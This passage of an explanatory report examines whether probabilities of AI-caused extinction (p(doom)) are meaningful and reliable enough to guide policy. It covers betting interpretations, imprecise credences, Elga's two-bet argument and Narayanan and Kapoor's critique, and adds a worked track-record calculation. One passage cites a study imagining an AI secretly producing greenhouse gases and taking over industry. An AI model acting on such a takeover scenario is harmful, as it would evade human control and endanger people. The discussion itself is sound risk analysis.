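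Bets measure credence more exactly. On the betting interpretation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces to Ramsey and de Finetti, your credence in a claim is the price at which you would be equally happy to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Nobody could collect on a ticket that pays out when everyone dies, but the person betting on extinction can be paid in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, plus inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. If we ignore what the money could earn in the meantime, that is a fair bet for someone who puts the chance of doom by 2030 at 50%.

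Ramsey and de Finetti then asked which sets of credences make sense together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists the standard rules: no probability is below 0, a certainty has a probability of 1, and if two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. The Dutch book argument shows that anyone willing to bet according to credences that break these rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

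Suppose Ann has a credence of 10% that an AI disaster will kill a million people by the end of 2031, and 80% that it won't. Unlike extinction, this disaster would leave people alive to settle bets. Ann will accept $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the disaster happens, and $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. A bookmaker buys both tickets.

| | Disaster happens | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
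| Ann receives for the two tickets | $90 | $90 |
| Ann pays on the disaster ticket | $100 | $0 |
| Ann pays on the no-disaster ticket | $0 | $100 |
| Ann's result | −$10 | −$10 |

If Ann's credences were 30% and 80%, the bookmaker would sell her the tickets instead, and she would pay $110 for a pair that returns $100. She is safe from both tricks only if her two credences add up to 100%.

This proves that Ann's credences are inconsistent, but it can't show that anyone's are accurate. The bookmaker can't guarantee a profit from a person who gives the disaster 0.001% and its absence 99.999%, or from a person who gives them 90% and 10%. We therefore can't use the argument to choose between LeCun's number and Hubinger's.

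The Dutch book argument also assumes that Ann will take either side of a bet at a single price. She might instead pay up to $1 for the disaster ticket, sell it for no less than $30, and decline to trade at any price in between. If she prices the no-disaster ticket to match, buying at up to $70 and selling at $99 or more, the bookmaker can't guarantee himself a profit. He would have to pay $129 to buy both tickets from her, and would get only $71 for selling her both. So exact credences have to be consistent with each other, but the argument doesn't show that everyone must have them.

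### Words and numbers

Scott Alexander's 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends assigning probabilities to one-off events. He points out that people who object to "5%" are usually happy with "unlikely". For example, a team of experts who found serious flaws in every planned rocket could sensibly report that people are unlikely to land on Mars by 2050. A landing on Pluto by then is very unlikely, and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy is far more unlikely than that. To express these differences in words, we would need a separate phrase for each level and a shared understanding of what each phrase means. A scale from 0 to 100 already provides both the levels and the shared meaning.

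If it makes sense to call AI doom "a lot less likely" than nuclear war, as LeCun does, it also makes sense to ask whether it is half as likely or a thousandth as likely. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects numerical probabilities but still uses words like "likely" and "unlikely". It doesn't work against someone who rejects those words too.

Alexander also appeals to the success of forecasters. When Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, gives events a 17% chance, they happen about 17% of the time. An oil trader who relied on the team's numbers would do better than one who picked numbers at random. If a critic denies that these numbers are really probabilities, Alexander offers to call them "shmrobabilities" and use them in exactly the same way. Von Mises could have accepted this offer, since he did not object to a second use of the word. But the team earned its record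 on questions that resolve within a few years, so a practical refuser can still deny that the record tells us anything about how reliable its forecasts of extinction are.

Alexander's claim about ignorance is weaker. He gives a 50% chance to heads on a fair coin, heads on a coin with an unknown bias, and either outcome of an unidentified process with two possible outcomes. He argues that 50% describes the balance between outcomes, not how much we know. He concludes that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should also say 50%, and that our actual estimates are lower because we know, for example, that most technologies have not destroyed it.

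But the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing could ask whether AI will be what finishes humanity off this century, then ask the same about nuclear war and about a pandemic. At most one of them can be, yet 50% for each adds up to 150%, and a bookmaker could sell that person a set of bets sure to lose money overall. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode that disputes all five of the essay's arguments without defending the frequency view, also rejects the 50%. Alexander doesn't need this claim to defend credences about AI, because everyone in the dispute knows something about the subject.

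### Risk and uncertainty

Other critics accept that people have beliefs about extinction but deny that those beliefs deserve exact odds. They often borrow a distinction from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, where we know the odds, from uncertainty, where we don't. A champagne maker knows that a fairly constant share of the bottles will burst and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone who starts an unusual business has no record of similar cases. Knight thought that people in business still estimate their chances, and may also estimate how reliable those estimates are.

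John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in 1937. He listed the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention, and wrote that there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" for them. He saw uncertainty as a matter of degree: absent from roulette, slight for life expectancy and moderate for the weather. He also wrote that the need to act forces us to behave as if we had calculated the odds.

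Neither economist thought questions about uncertain events were meaningless. The European war began two years after Keynes's article. People in 1937 who thought it likely enough to dig air-raid shelters were judging a real possibility, and they could have said it was more likely than war with Brazil.

Commentators applied Knight's distinction to AI in September 2026. They argued that existential threats fall under uncertainty rather than risk because there are no past cases to calculate odds from. In their view, a figure like 10% gives an illusion of precision if we read it like lottery odds. But this argument permits numbers as long as everyone understands them as personal confidence. It also doesn't justify ignoring the danger, since a threat to the whole species could deserve attention even if its odds are tiny.

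The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In a typical example, an urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. You draw one marble and can win $100.

| Bet | You win if the marble is | Winning marbles |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 30 |
| II | blue | between 0 and 60 |
| III | red or yellow | between 30 and 90 |
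| IV | blue or yellow | 60 |

Many people prefer I to II and also prefer IV to III, because they like to know their odds. No single set of credences can explain both choices. Preferring I to II means thinking red more likely than blue, but preferring IV to III means thinking the opposite, since yellow wins in both III and IV and so makes no difference to that choice.

Savage had proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if they had an exact credence in every event. The urn choices break one of those conditions. Ellsberg reported that Savage himself made these choices and, after reflection, wanted to keep them, which suggests that they are not just a slip. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some later experiments found them less common than people had assumed. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain them as a habit from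 ordinary life, where someone who offers you a bet may well have rigged it.

Even if the preference for known odds is reasonable, it doesn't follow that people should have no credence in blue. People who know nothing else about the mixture still know that the urn contains at most 60 blue marbles, so the chance of drawing one is at most two thirds.

### A range instead of a number

An imprecise credence is the middle position between an exact number and no number. It represents a belief by a range of probabilities. For the urn, the credence in red is one third and the credence in blue is the whole range from zero to two thirds. You can picture the range as a committee whose members each have exact credences that the evidence allows, and you believe only what all of them agree on.

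A range can express how much evidence we have. Suppose we have tossed one coin a hundred times and seen about fifty heads. We have never tossed a second coin, which may be biased. Someone who uses exact credences would probably give heads 50% for both coins. Someone who uses ranges would give 50% for the first coin and a wide range for the second. Defenders of exact credences answer that the difference shows up later, because one more toss should hardly change our view of the first coin but could change our view of the second a good deal. This is true, but it doesn't explain why someone might prefer to bet on the first coin now.

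Exact numbers look most arbitrary when the evidence is strange. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see why the chance that the next object is toothpaste should be 54% rather than 18% or 91%. A range from 10% to 80% seems easier to justify, although Elga argues against using such ranges.

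Suppose someone says that their credence in extinction by AI this century runs from 0.001% to 30%. They have quantified the risk, because their range rules out numbers at both ends. They disagree with anyone who says one in a million and with anyone who thinks extinction is more likely than not. They haven't dismissed the risk either, since even the lowest figure implies 83,000 expected deaths, and Hubinger's 10% falls well inside the range. They can't say whether 10% is a better estimate than 0.1%, but they can say that AI is more likely than an asteroid to kill everyone, if Ord's estimate for asteroids is right.

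A speaker who gives a wide range still has to revise both ends in response to new evidence. If the speaker learns something ten times more probable in a world that is heading for extinction than in one that isn't, Bayes' rule raises the low end from 0.001% to about 0.01% and the high end from 30% to about 81%. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would lower the original range to between 0.0001% and about 4%.

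A range from 0 to 100% would be useless for this purpose. Committee members at 0 or 100% stay there whatever happens, and the members in between still cover the whole range after they update. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Someone with no idea at all about extinction, in this strict sense, could watch AI systems take over one country after another and still have no idea. Most people who say they have no idea would change their minds long before then, so they must already exclude some probabilities.

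One difficulty with imprecise credences is that the ends of the range look as arbitrary as a single number would, since it is unclear why an end should be 0.001% and not 0.002%. Defenders can answer that the ends are blurred too, so we should read them as rough limits.

The philosopher Roger White raised another difficulty. Suppose you know nothing about some claim, but I find out whether it is true. I write whichever is true, the claim or its denial, on the heads side of a fair coin, and the other on the tails side. I paint over the heads and tails markings first, so you can't tell which side is which. Then I toss the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up. Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 50%. Now you know the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads has to spread over the same enormous range as your credence in the claim. The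 same would have happened if the denial had landed facing up, which is odd, since you seem to have learned nothing about the coin. Defenders reply that each committee member is being reasonable, because someone who was 90% sure of the claim should now be 90% sure of heads.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never have an imprecise credence, because no good rule connects a range of probabilities to a decision. He imagines someone offering you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one right after the other. You know in advance that both are coming and that you will learn nothing about the weather in between.

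| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

Taking both bets guarantees $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. Someone with an exact credence never refuses both, because Bet A is attractive if the chance of rain is below 60%, Bet B is attractive if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. If your credence in rain instead runs from 10% to 80%, the expected value of Bet A runs from $12.50 at 10% to −$5 at 80%, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. It seems that you may then refuse each bet when it is offered, but if you do, you give up a guaranteed $5.

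A defender of ranges could adopt a stricter rule, but Elga finds fault with each one he considers. You could bet according to the middle of the range, 45%, but then you might as well have an exact credence of 45%. You could let your choices narrow your range, so that refusing Bet A makes you more confident of rain, but refusing a bet isn't evidence about the weather. You could plan to accept Bet B whenever you have refused Bet A. Elga answers that if you care only about money, Bet B offers the same prospects whether or not you have refused another bet, so you should be just as free to refuse it.

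The main reply is that at least one rule avoids the trap. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, considers a cautious person who judges each option by its lowest expected value across the range and thinks ahead. If she takes Bet A, she will then take Bet B, because a certain $5 is better than an expected value that could be as low as −$5. If she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B, because its expected value could be as low as −$7.50, and end up with nothing. She foresees this at the start, so she takes both bets.

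In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga accepted that this rule escapes his criticisms, but noted that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid receiving relevant information. Chandler also showed that several looser rules permit a person to refuse both bets. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue more broadly that people can choose rationally using ranges, and that Elga's assumptions are too strong. The dispute is now about which rule to use and how much odd behaviour to accept, so Elga hasn't shown that ranges are irrational.

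Elga argues that a perfectly rational person must have an exact credence about everything, including extinction. If he is right, the in-principle refusal to quantify extinction risk fails. But he leaves open whether the same evidence could permit different exact credences, so his argument gives no grounds for choosing between 0.001% and 30%.

### Which versions of "meaningless" survive?

If "meaningless" means that 10% is not a frequency, the critics are right, because there is no series of worlds with advanced AI in which we can count extinctions. But Hubinger never claimed that there was, and the same objection would rule out a probability for any historical or political event considered by itself.

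Critics can also say that no fact makes 10% the correct number, and many subjectivists would agree, as de Finetti certainly would have. So we should be suspicious of the phrase "the probability of extinction" and ask whose probability it is and what evidence they have. Two people can disagree about such a number because they weigh the same evidence differently, and there may be no further fact that would show either of them to be irrational. The choice of number still isn't arbitrary, because someone who keeps the same credence after learning something important has made a mistake, whichever number they started with.

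A number also means nothing if the speaker hasn't said which outcome it covers and by when, but a clear definition cures that.

The strongest of these objections is that a single exact number is too precise for the evidence. Ellsberg's urn and the toothpaste example support it, and Elga's argument doesn't refute it. But it is an argument for giving a range, so someone who accepts it still has to say which numbers they rule out.

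None of this supports the claim that nobody can have a meaningful degree of belief about extinction by AI. Someone who makes that claim can't consistently call the danger remote or far-fetched, or compare it with an asteroid or a nuclear war, because doing so expresses a degree of belief. They would also have to explain why Keynes's contemporaries could sensibly fear a European war. Khlaaf could keep her point about science by saying, correctly, that p(doom) isn't a scientific measurement. It would still be an opinion that evidence may support well or badly.

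Some critics who seem to be calling the numbers meaningless are objecting to how the public will interpret them. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, grants that credences can be useful for comparing and updating beliefs. He objects that when the public hears "10%" from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, they assume that the number comes from data or a model, and from an expert with a record of such predictions. Alexander sees less of a problem. He compares quoting a scientist's p(doom) with reporting that climatologists believe in global warming, since both point to arguments that people can read. But climatologists have measurements that others can check, whereas Hubinger's number rests mostly on judgement. Hubinger could address much of Gold's complaint by giving a range and explaining how he arrived at it.

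## Are estimates of AI extinction risk too unreliable to guide policy?

A person can accept that Hubinger's 10% expresses a meaningful belief and still think no government should act on it. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student, made the best-known case for this position in their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They reposted it with a new preface in October 2026 because p(doom) was by then driving public debate "to an unprecedented degree".

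They reject less than their title might suggest. They largely agree with Scott Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. They don't mind academics forecasting extinction, think companies may find such forecasts helpful, and welcome forecasts of AI's test scores and economic effects. In the preface they say they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and are writing for the people who receive these numbers, especially policymakers. Narayanan advises the expert panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey. He calls its work extremely valuable, although the survey also asked how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity, which is close to the kind of forecast he thinks governments shouldn't use.

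Some critics overlooked these concessions. Shapira (2024), in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??*, accused Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. That would be a good reply to someone who thinks one-off events have no probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is that nobody has given a sceptic any reason to accept a particular number. A forecaster could give a reason by citing similar past cases, deducing the number from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust their judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

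### Similar cases

Most risk estimates start from a reference class. If a car insurer chose a different set of drivers, its estimate might change by 20%, which is accurate enough for its business. Political events have less obvious reference classes, but forecasters still predict them well. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction by AI is much further from anything on record. People have compared it with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. We most need to know whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and we can't learn that from any of these cases.

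In work described in *Forecasting AI overview*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt built a reference class for AI catastrophes from historical disasters and extinctions, reasoning that most expert forecasters start from such a class and then adjust. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* also appeals to history, but argues that any estimate should start from a base rate of zero because humans have never gone extinct.

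An event that has never happened can still have a probability above zero. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Humans have survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, so the rule gives about a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction per century. That estimate doesn't help much with AI risk, because nobody was building AI in any of those centuries, and because we could only have observed a record in which humans survived.

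The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability, including the subjective one. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* applies his argument to p(doom). As with Broad's Mr Smith, the number depends on how we classify the case. Someone with a subjective probability can fairly answer that they gave every classification some weight, but the weights are then a matter of judgement. An insurer's judgement makes little difference because the candidate classes give similar probabilities. If one class gives 0.03% and another gives 99%, the final number depends almost entirely on judgement.

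### Theory

A good enough theory can replace past cases as the basis for a probability. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a burglar at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Narayanan and Kapoor use the story to show that a deduced probability needs a reliable model of the situation. Astronomers have such a model for asteroids. For AI, researchers have estimated how much computing power it would take to match a human brain, but those estimates rest on much shakier assumptions than the asteroid model and don't address whether people would lose control of AI.

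Physical limits can rule out a particular route to extinction. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports that a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that an AI could not wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons because there are too few working warheads. The study did find extinction plausible if an AI secretly made huge quantities of very powerful greenhouse gases. The article asks why an AI that could take over so much industry unnoticed couldn't also make more warheads. This is a good question, and it shows how much even a physical limit depends on assumptions about what the AI can do.

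Extrapolating from smaller disasters is also risky without a theory. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which large attacks are rarer than small ones by a predictable factor. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. But the death tolls in the data span a factor of about a thousand, and the extension covers a further factor of ten million. If the trend bends very slightly downwards, the estimate falls by a factor of a thousand or more. There are far fewer deaths from AI to extrapolate from, and they come from today's systems, whereas Hubinger is worried about later ones.

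### Judgement

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters. A December 2024 survey of AI researchers found less spread. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them put the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Cosmos Institute compares the situation to a room of cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the risk of heart failure at anything from 0.1% to 99%. We would conclude that the scans hadn't determined their answers, not that heart failure has no probability.

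How the question is asked can affect the answer even more than who is asked. In a survey of college graduates that titotal describes, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 2% when people answered in percentages. The researchers later gave people from the same group examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Experts' estimates may be more stable than the public's, but this is strong evidence that people can give a number without having any stable belief about the risk.

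Some people also overestimate rare events because they want to be modest. titotal imagines Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and has to estimate the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. Geologists' best estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's is about 700 times too high.

Averaging people's estimates of extinction risk doesn't make them reliable. It cancels out independent mistakes, because some are too high and others too low, but it can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that combining such hunches only produces another one. The result also depends on which average we choose. The ordinary average of 10% and one in a million is 5%, but the geometric mean, which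 researchers often prefer for numbers that differ by large factors, is 0.03%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that better models wouldn't fully remove the guesswork. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that an estimate has to allow for the possibility that the reasoning behind it is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used the same point to show why confident arguments for safety can't support extremely low probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so somebody has to guess. But this is also true of estimates of asteroid risk, which we still use. How much the guess matters depends on how good the rest of the argument is.

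### Can a track record show whom to trust?

We often trust people's judgement without understanding it because they have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why this won't work for extinction. First, skill at predicting other events may not carry over. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't start preparing. Second, they argue that a forecaster could consistently overestimate rare events without it ever showing in their scores.

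Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probability of each event. F always reports it, but G never goes below 1%, so G says 1% for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. This makes F the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor say that to have a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G, we would need around a hundred million forecasts from each on the log score and a trillion on the Brier score. They conclude that G's error is "simply empirically undetectable".

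These huge numbers depend on the assumption that F and G answer different questions. Each forecaster's average score then depends partly on how hard their questions happened to be, and this luck makes G's tiny disadvantage hard to detect. In most tournaments, people answer the same questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doesn't work out that case, so the calculation below is original to this report.

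Let p be the true probability of an event and ε be G's minimum of 0.01. If p is at least 1%, F and G give the same answer and their scores cancel out. If p is lower, F does slightly better when the event doesn't happen, by about ε − p on a log score with natural logarithms. When it does happen, F does worse by ln(ε/p). F's average advantage on such a question is therefore about

(ε − p) − p × ln(ε/p)

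The average over all questions, including the 99% on which F and G agree, is ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question. The variance of the difference, which measures how much luck affects it, is also about ε²/4. After N questions, F's expected lead is Nε²/4 and the standard deviation, the typical size of the swing due to luck, is √N × ε/2. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so

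N = (2 × 1.645 / ε)² ≈ 108,000

On the Brier score, the average advantage is ε³/3 and the variance is ε⁴/3, which gives N = 3 × 1.645² / ε² ≈ 81,000. Both results assume that luck follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true because a handful of unlikely events decide the outcome. Correcting for this raises the numbers to about 140,000 and 100,000.

| | Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | Different questions, with constant factors included | Same questions |
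|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | about 100 million | about 2 billion | about 140,000 |
| Brier score | about 1 trillion | about 2 trillion | about 100,000 |

The middle column is higher than the first because Narayanan and Kapoor worked out only how the numbers grow as ε shrinks and left out the constants.

A simple count makes the last column easier to believe. Of 140,000 questions, about 1,400 concern events with a true probability below 1%. G gives each of those events a 1% probability, so its forecasts imply that 14 will happen. Their true probabilities average 0.5%, so about seven will happen. The comparison depends entirely on distinguishing seven events from 14, which is difficult but possible.

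It would still take one person 38 years to answer 140,000 questions at ten a day. But the organisers could leave out every question on which F and G agree, since those don't affect the comparison. About 1,400 questions would then be enough, which a team could manage.

The example also makes G's error look harder to detect than the one Narayanan and Kapoor were worried about. They began with someone who gives 1% to events that have a one-in-a-million chance, whereas G's forecasts for rare events are on average only double the true probability. If their forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, we can already be suspicious, because there is only a 5% chance of that if the forecasts are right.

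If G's minimum were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%, the comparison would take 1.4 billion shared questions, and still 140,000 if the organisers kept only those on which F and G disagree. So we can use a track record to identify someone who says 1% far too often, but we can't realistically use one to decide whether to believe 1 in 10,000 or one in a million.

The calculation doesn't answer the objection about the election expert and the aliens. We could test people on 1,400 rare events, such as whether a particular volcano will erupt this month or a particular head of government will die in office. A forecaster who did well would have shown skill at predicting such events, but we'd still have to decide whether that skill extends to superintelligent AI. This is the stronger of the two reasons for distrusting track records.

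### Do the errors run upwards?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high. People who think AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They say a high p(doom) has also become a way for AI safety researchers to show commitment. If election forecasters shared a bias towards the party in power, a few elections would expose it, but no comparable events can expose a shared bias about extinction.

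This is plausible, but there are biases in the other direction too. titotal mentions our tendency to expect the future to resemble the present and to avoid information that would frighten us. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that they find such reasons less persuasive. But to know which biases are stronger, we would need to compare the estimates with the real risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say nobody can do.

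They also argue that the log score encourages high numbers. A forecaster who says zero and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, so someone who is unsure should report the higher end of their range. Suppose you think the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The best answer under the log score is the mean, 2.8%, which is higher than three of your four possibilities. If you picked one of four urns at random, and black balls made up those four shares of their contents, you would draw a black ball 2.8% of the time, so the answer isn't inflated. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in another footnote that the score rewards the mean, and suggest that the median may be closer to what we intuitively call a belief. But the mean is the right number for deciding whether to take a precaution.

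### What a government owes the public

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for their evidence. They compare this with odds on a horse race, which the public can accept or ignore. A government doesn't give its citizens that choice when it makes burdensome rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a ban on openly releasing powerful AI models would hurt companies and users who benefit from those models, and the government would owe them a better reason than an expert's hunch.

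This is a good argument against using Hubinger's 10% as the whole justification for a law, but not against a law that has other reasons behind it. A minister could point to the attack on Hugging Face, explain how a more capable system might do worse, and propose a rule without mentioning p(doom). Some voters would still reject the rule, but they could examine each step of the argument for it, which they can't do with a number that nobody can explain.

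Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that officials will misunderstand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Most specialists consider that number terrifying. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

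Narayanan and Kapoor accept probabilities in policy when the record is better. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, their follow-up to the repost, they praise calculations that multiply probabilities by losses for showing how badly governments neglect pandemics. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that preparing would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. But Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with extending the method to extinction by AI or to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

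It isn't obvious where that line falls. Smith mainly worries that an angry teenager might order lethal viruses with AI's help and start a pandemic. We have records of pandemics, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard a government can estimate the risk of one that kills 1% of humanity. A virus that kills nearly everyone has no precedent, and estimating its probability from ordinary pandemics would require extrapolating beyond the data, as titotal did with terrorism. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept estimates for the smaller pandemic and reject them for the one that kills nearly everyone, but the same laboratory safeguards might prevent both.

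### Do numbers make forecasters accountable?

Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute, answered the essay in 2024. She argued that everyone makes claims about the future, and that people who avoid numbers make them less clearly. The intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to phrases such as "probably not", and their answers varied widely. Hickman has to guess what probability Narayanan and Kapoor mean when they call a risk "negligible".

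Critics of numerical estimates sometimes rely on vague words for their own forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that they "have not tried to quantify probabilities" but describe the future they expect as "the median outcome". Read literally, that means they think the actual outcome is as likely to be more dramatic than the one they describe as less. A forecast in vague words can be just as uncertain as a numerical one, but readers can at least see what the guess is when it is given as a number.

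But stating a guess clearly doesn't make it a better guess. titotal gives the example of someone who has no idea how many people live in Tanzania, but still knows the number is far below 20 billion and above ten thousand, so even a bad guess tells us something. The probability of extinction has no such natural limits, and a guess about it could be wrong by a much larger factor.

Hickman's example of how two people might revise their estimates shows both why numbers are useful and why they are hard to use. One person initially puts the risk of extinction at one in a million. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack, which they had given a 1% chance, shuts down the American power grid for a day, and they raise their estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies an initial estimate of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the person's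 actual one. They could have moved to 1 in 10,000 at most. If Hickman had written "very unlikely" and "unlikely", nobody could have found the mistake. But she works in forecasting and chose the numbers herself, so the mistake also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that few people handle tiny probabilities well.

Her argument about accountability is stronger for events that we can check. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% a few days later, 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February. In the same weeks, *Foreign Policy* and Al Jazeera published articles saying that Russia probably or certainly wouldn't invade. The invasion began on 24 February, and anyone could look up who had been closer. No date will ever settle an argument about p(doom) like this. If the world survives, both Hubinger and LeCun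 can say they thought survival was more likely than extinction.

Hickman suggests judging people on shorter-term questions about AI instead. Someone who is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves deserves less trust when they call it hype. Todd found that the superforecasters have done badly on that test. We can use the test to decide whose views on the speed of progress to trust, but a person could be right about speed and wrong about whether a superintelligent AI would kill anyone.

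The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for questions that connect the two. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. This is an improvement, because a sceptic who says in advance which events would worry them can't easily explain those events away later. It doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because we can check whether an event happened and whether the sceptic updated as promised, but not whether they updated by the right amount.

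The reposted *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* says in its preface that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. That is a little harsh, because the institute's 2026 survey shows what speed of progress its estimates are based on, and its AIRO project includes smaller disasters, for which we can check the estimates. But we would still have to extrapolate from those disasters to extinction, and we don't yet have a theory for doing that.

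### Forecasts that depend on what governments do

A reader's comment under the 2024 essay raises a problem that better forecasting records wouldn't fix. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids without predicting what people will do about it, but the risk from AI depends on the people who build the systems and try to make them safe. Each p(doom) therefore includes a guess about how companies and governments will behave. Another reader, commenting on Hanania's article, suspected that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, it would be a mistake to cite their low estimates as an argument against restrictions.

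A government needs two estimates of the probability of extinction, one with a policy and one without it. The difference is the policy's effect on the risk. In a discussion on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, a risk analysis researcher recommends starting with the decision and asking at what probability we would choose differently, since p(doom) matters only for specific decisions. If a rule is worth having at both 0.1% and 10%, nobody needs to settle which is right. So a forecast can be off by a factor of a hundred and still be good enough for some decisions, which Narayanan and Kapoor's general conclusion doesn't allow for.

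Even a reliable estimate can leave out what a decision-maker needs to know. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers. They carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. In the same way, a government that knew the risk of extinction from AI was 10% still wouldn't know whether to guard laboratories or data centres.

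### 10%, 0.38% and one in a million

Most of the argument applies equally to high and low estimates. Hubinger has no reference class for his 10%, and LeCun has none for his asteroid comparison. The superforecasters behind the 0.38% estimate earned their excellent records on events that resolve in months or a few years. Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore can't dismiss Hubinger's estimate as guesswork and then quote 0.38% as reassurance.

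The suspicion of upward bias is the only objection specific to high estimates, and it is one of the weaker parts of the essay. The shortage of evidence is a bigger problem for very low estimates. If we had comparable cases, we would need 29 in a row without a disaster to be 95% confident that the risk is below 10%, about 790 to be equally confident that it is below 0.38%, and about three million to be confident that it is below one in a million. Since no such cases exist, anyone defending one in a million needs a theory of AI risk as good as the one we have for asteroids, whereas someone who says 10% is claiming to know much less.

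## What does it mean to call AI extinction science fiction?

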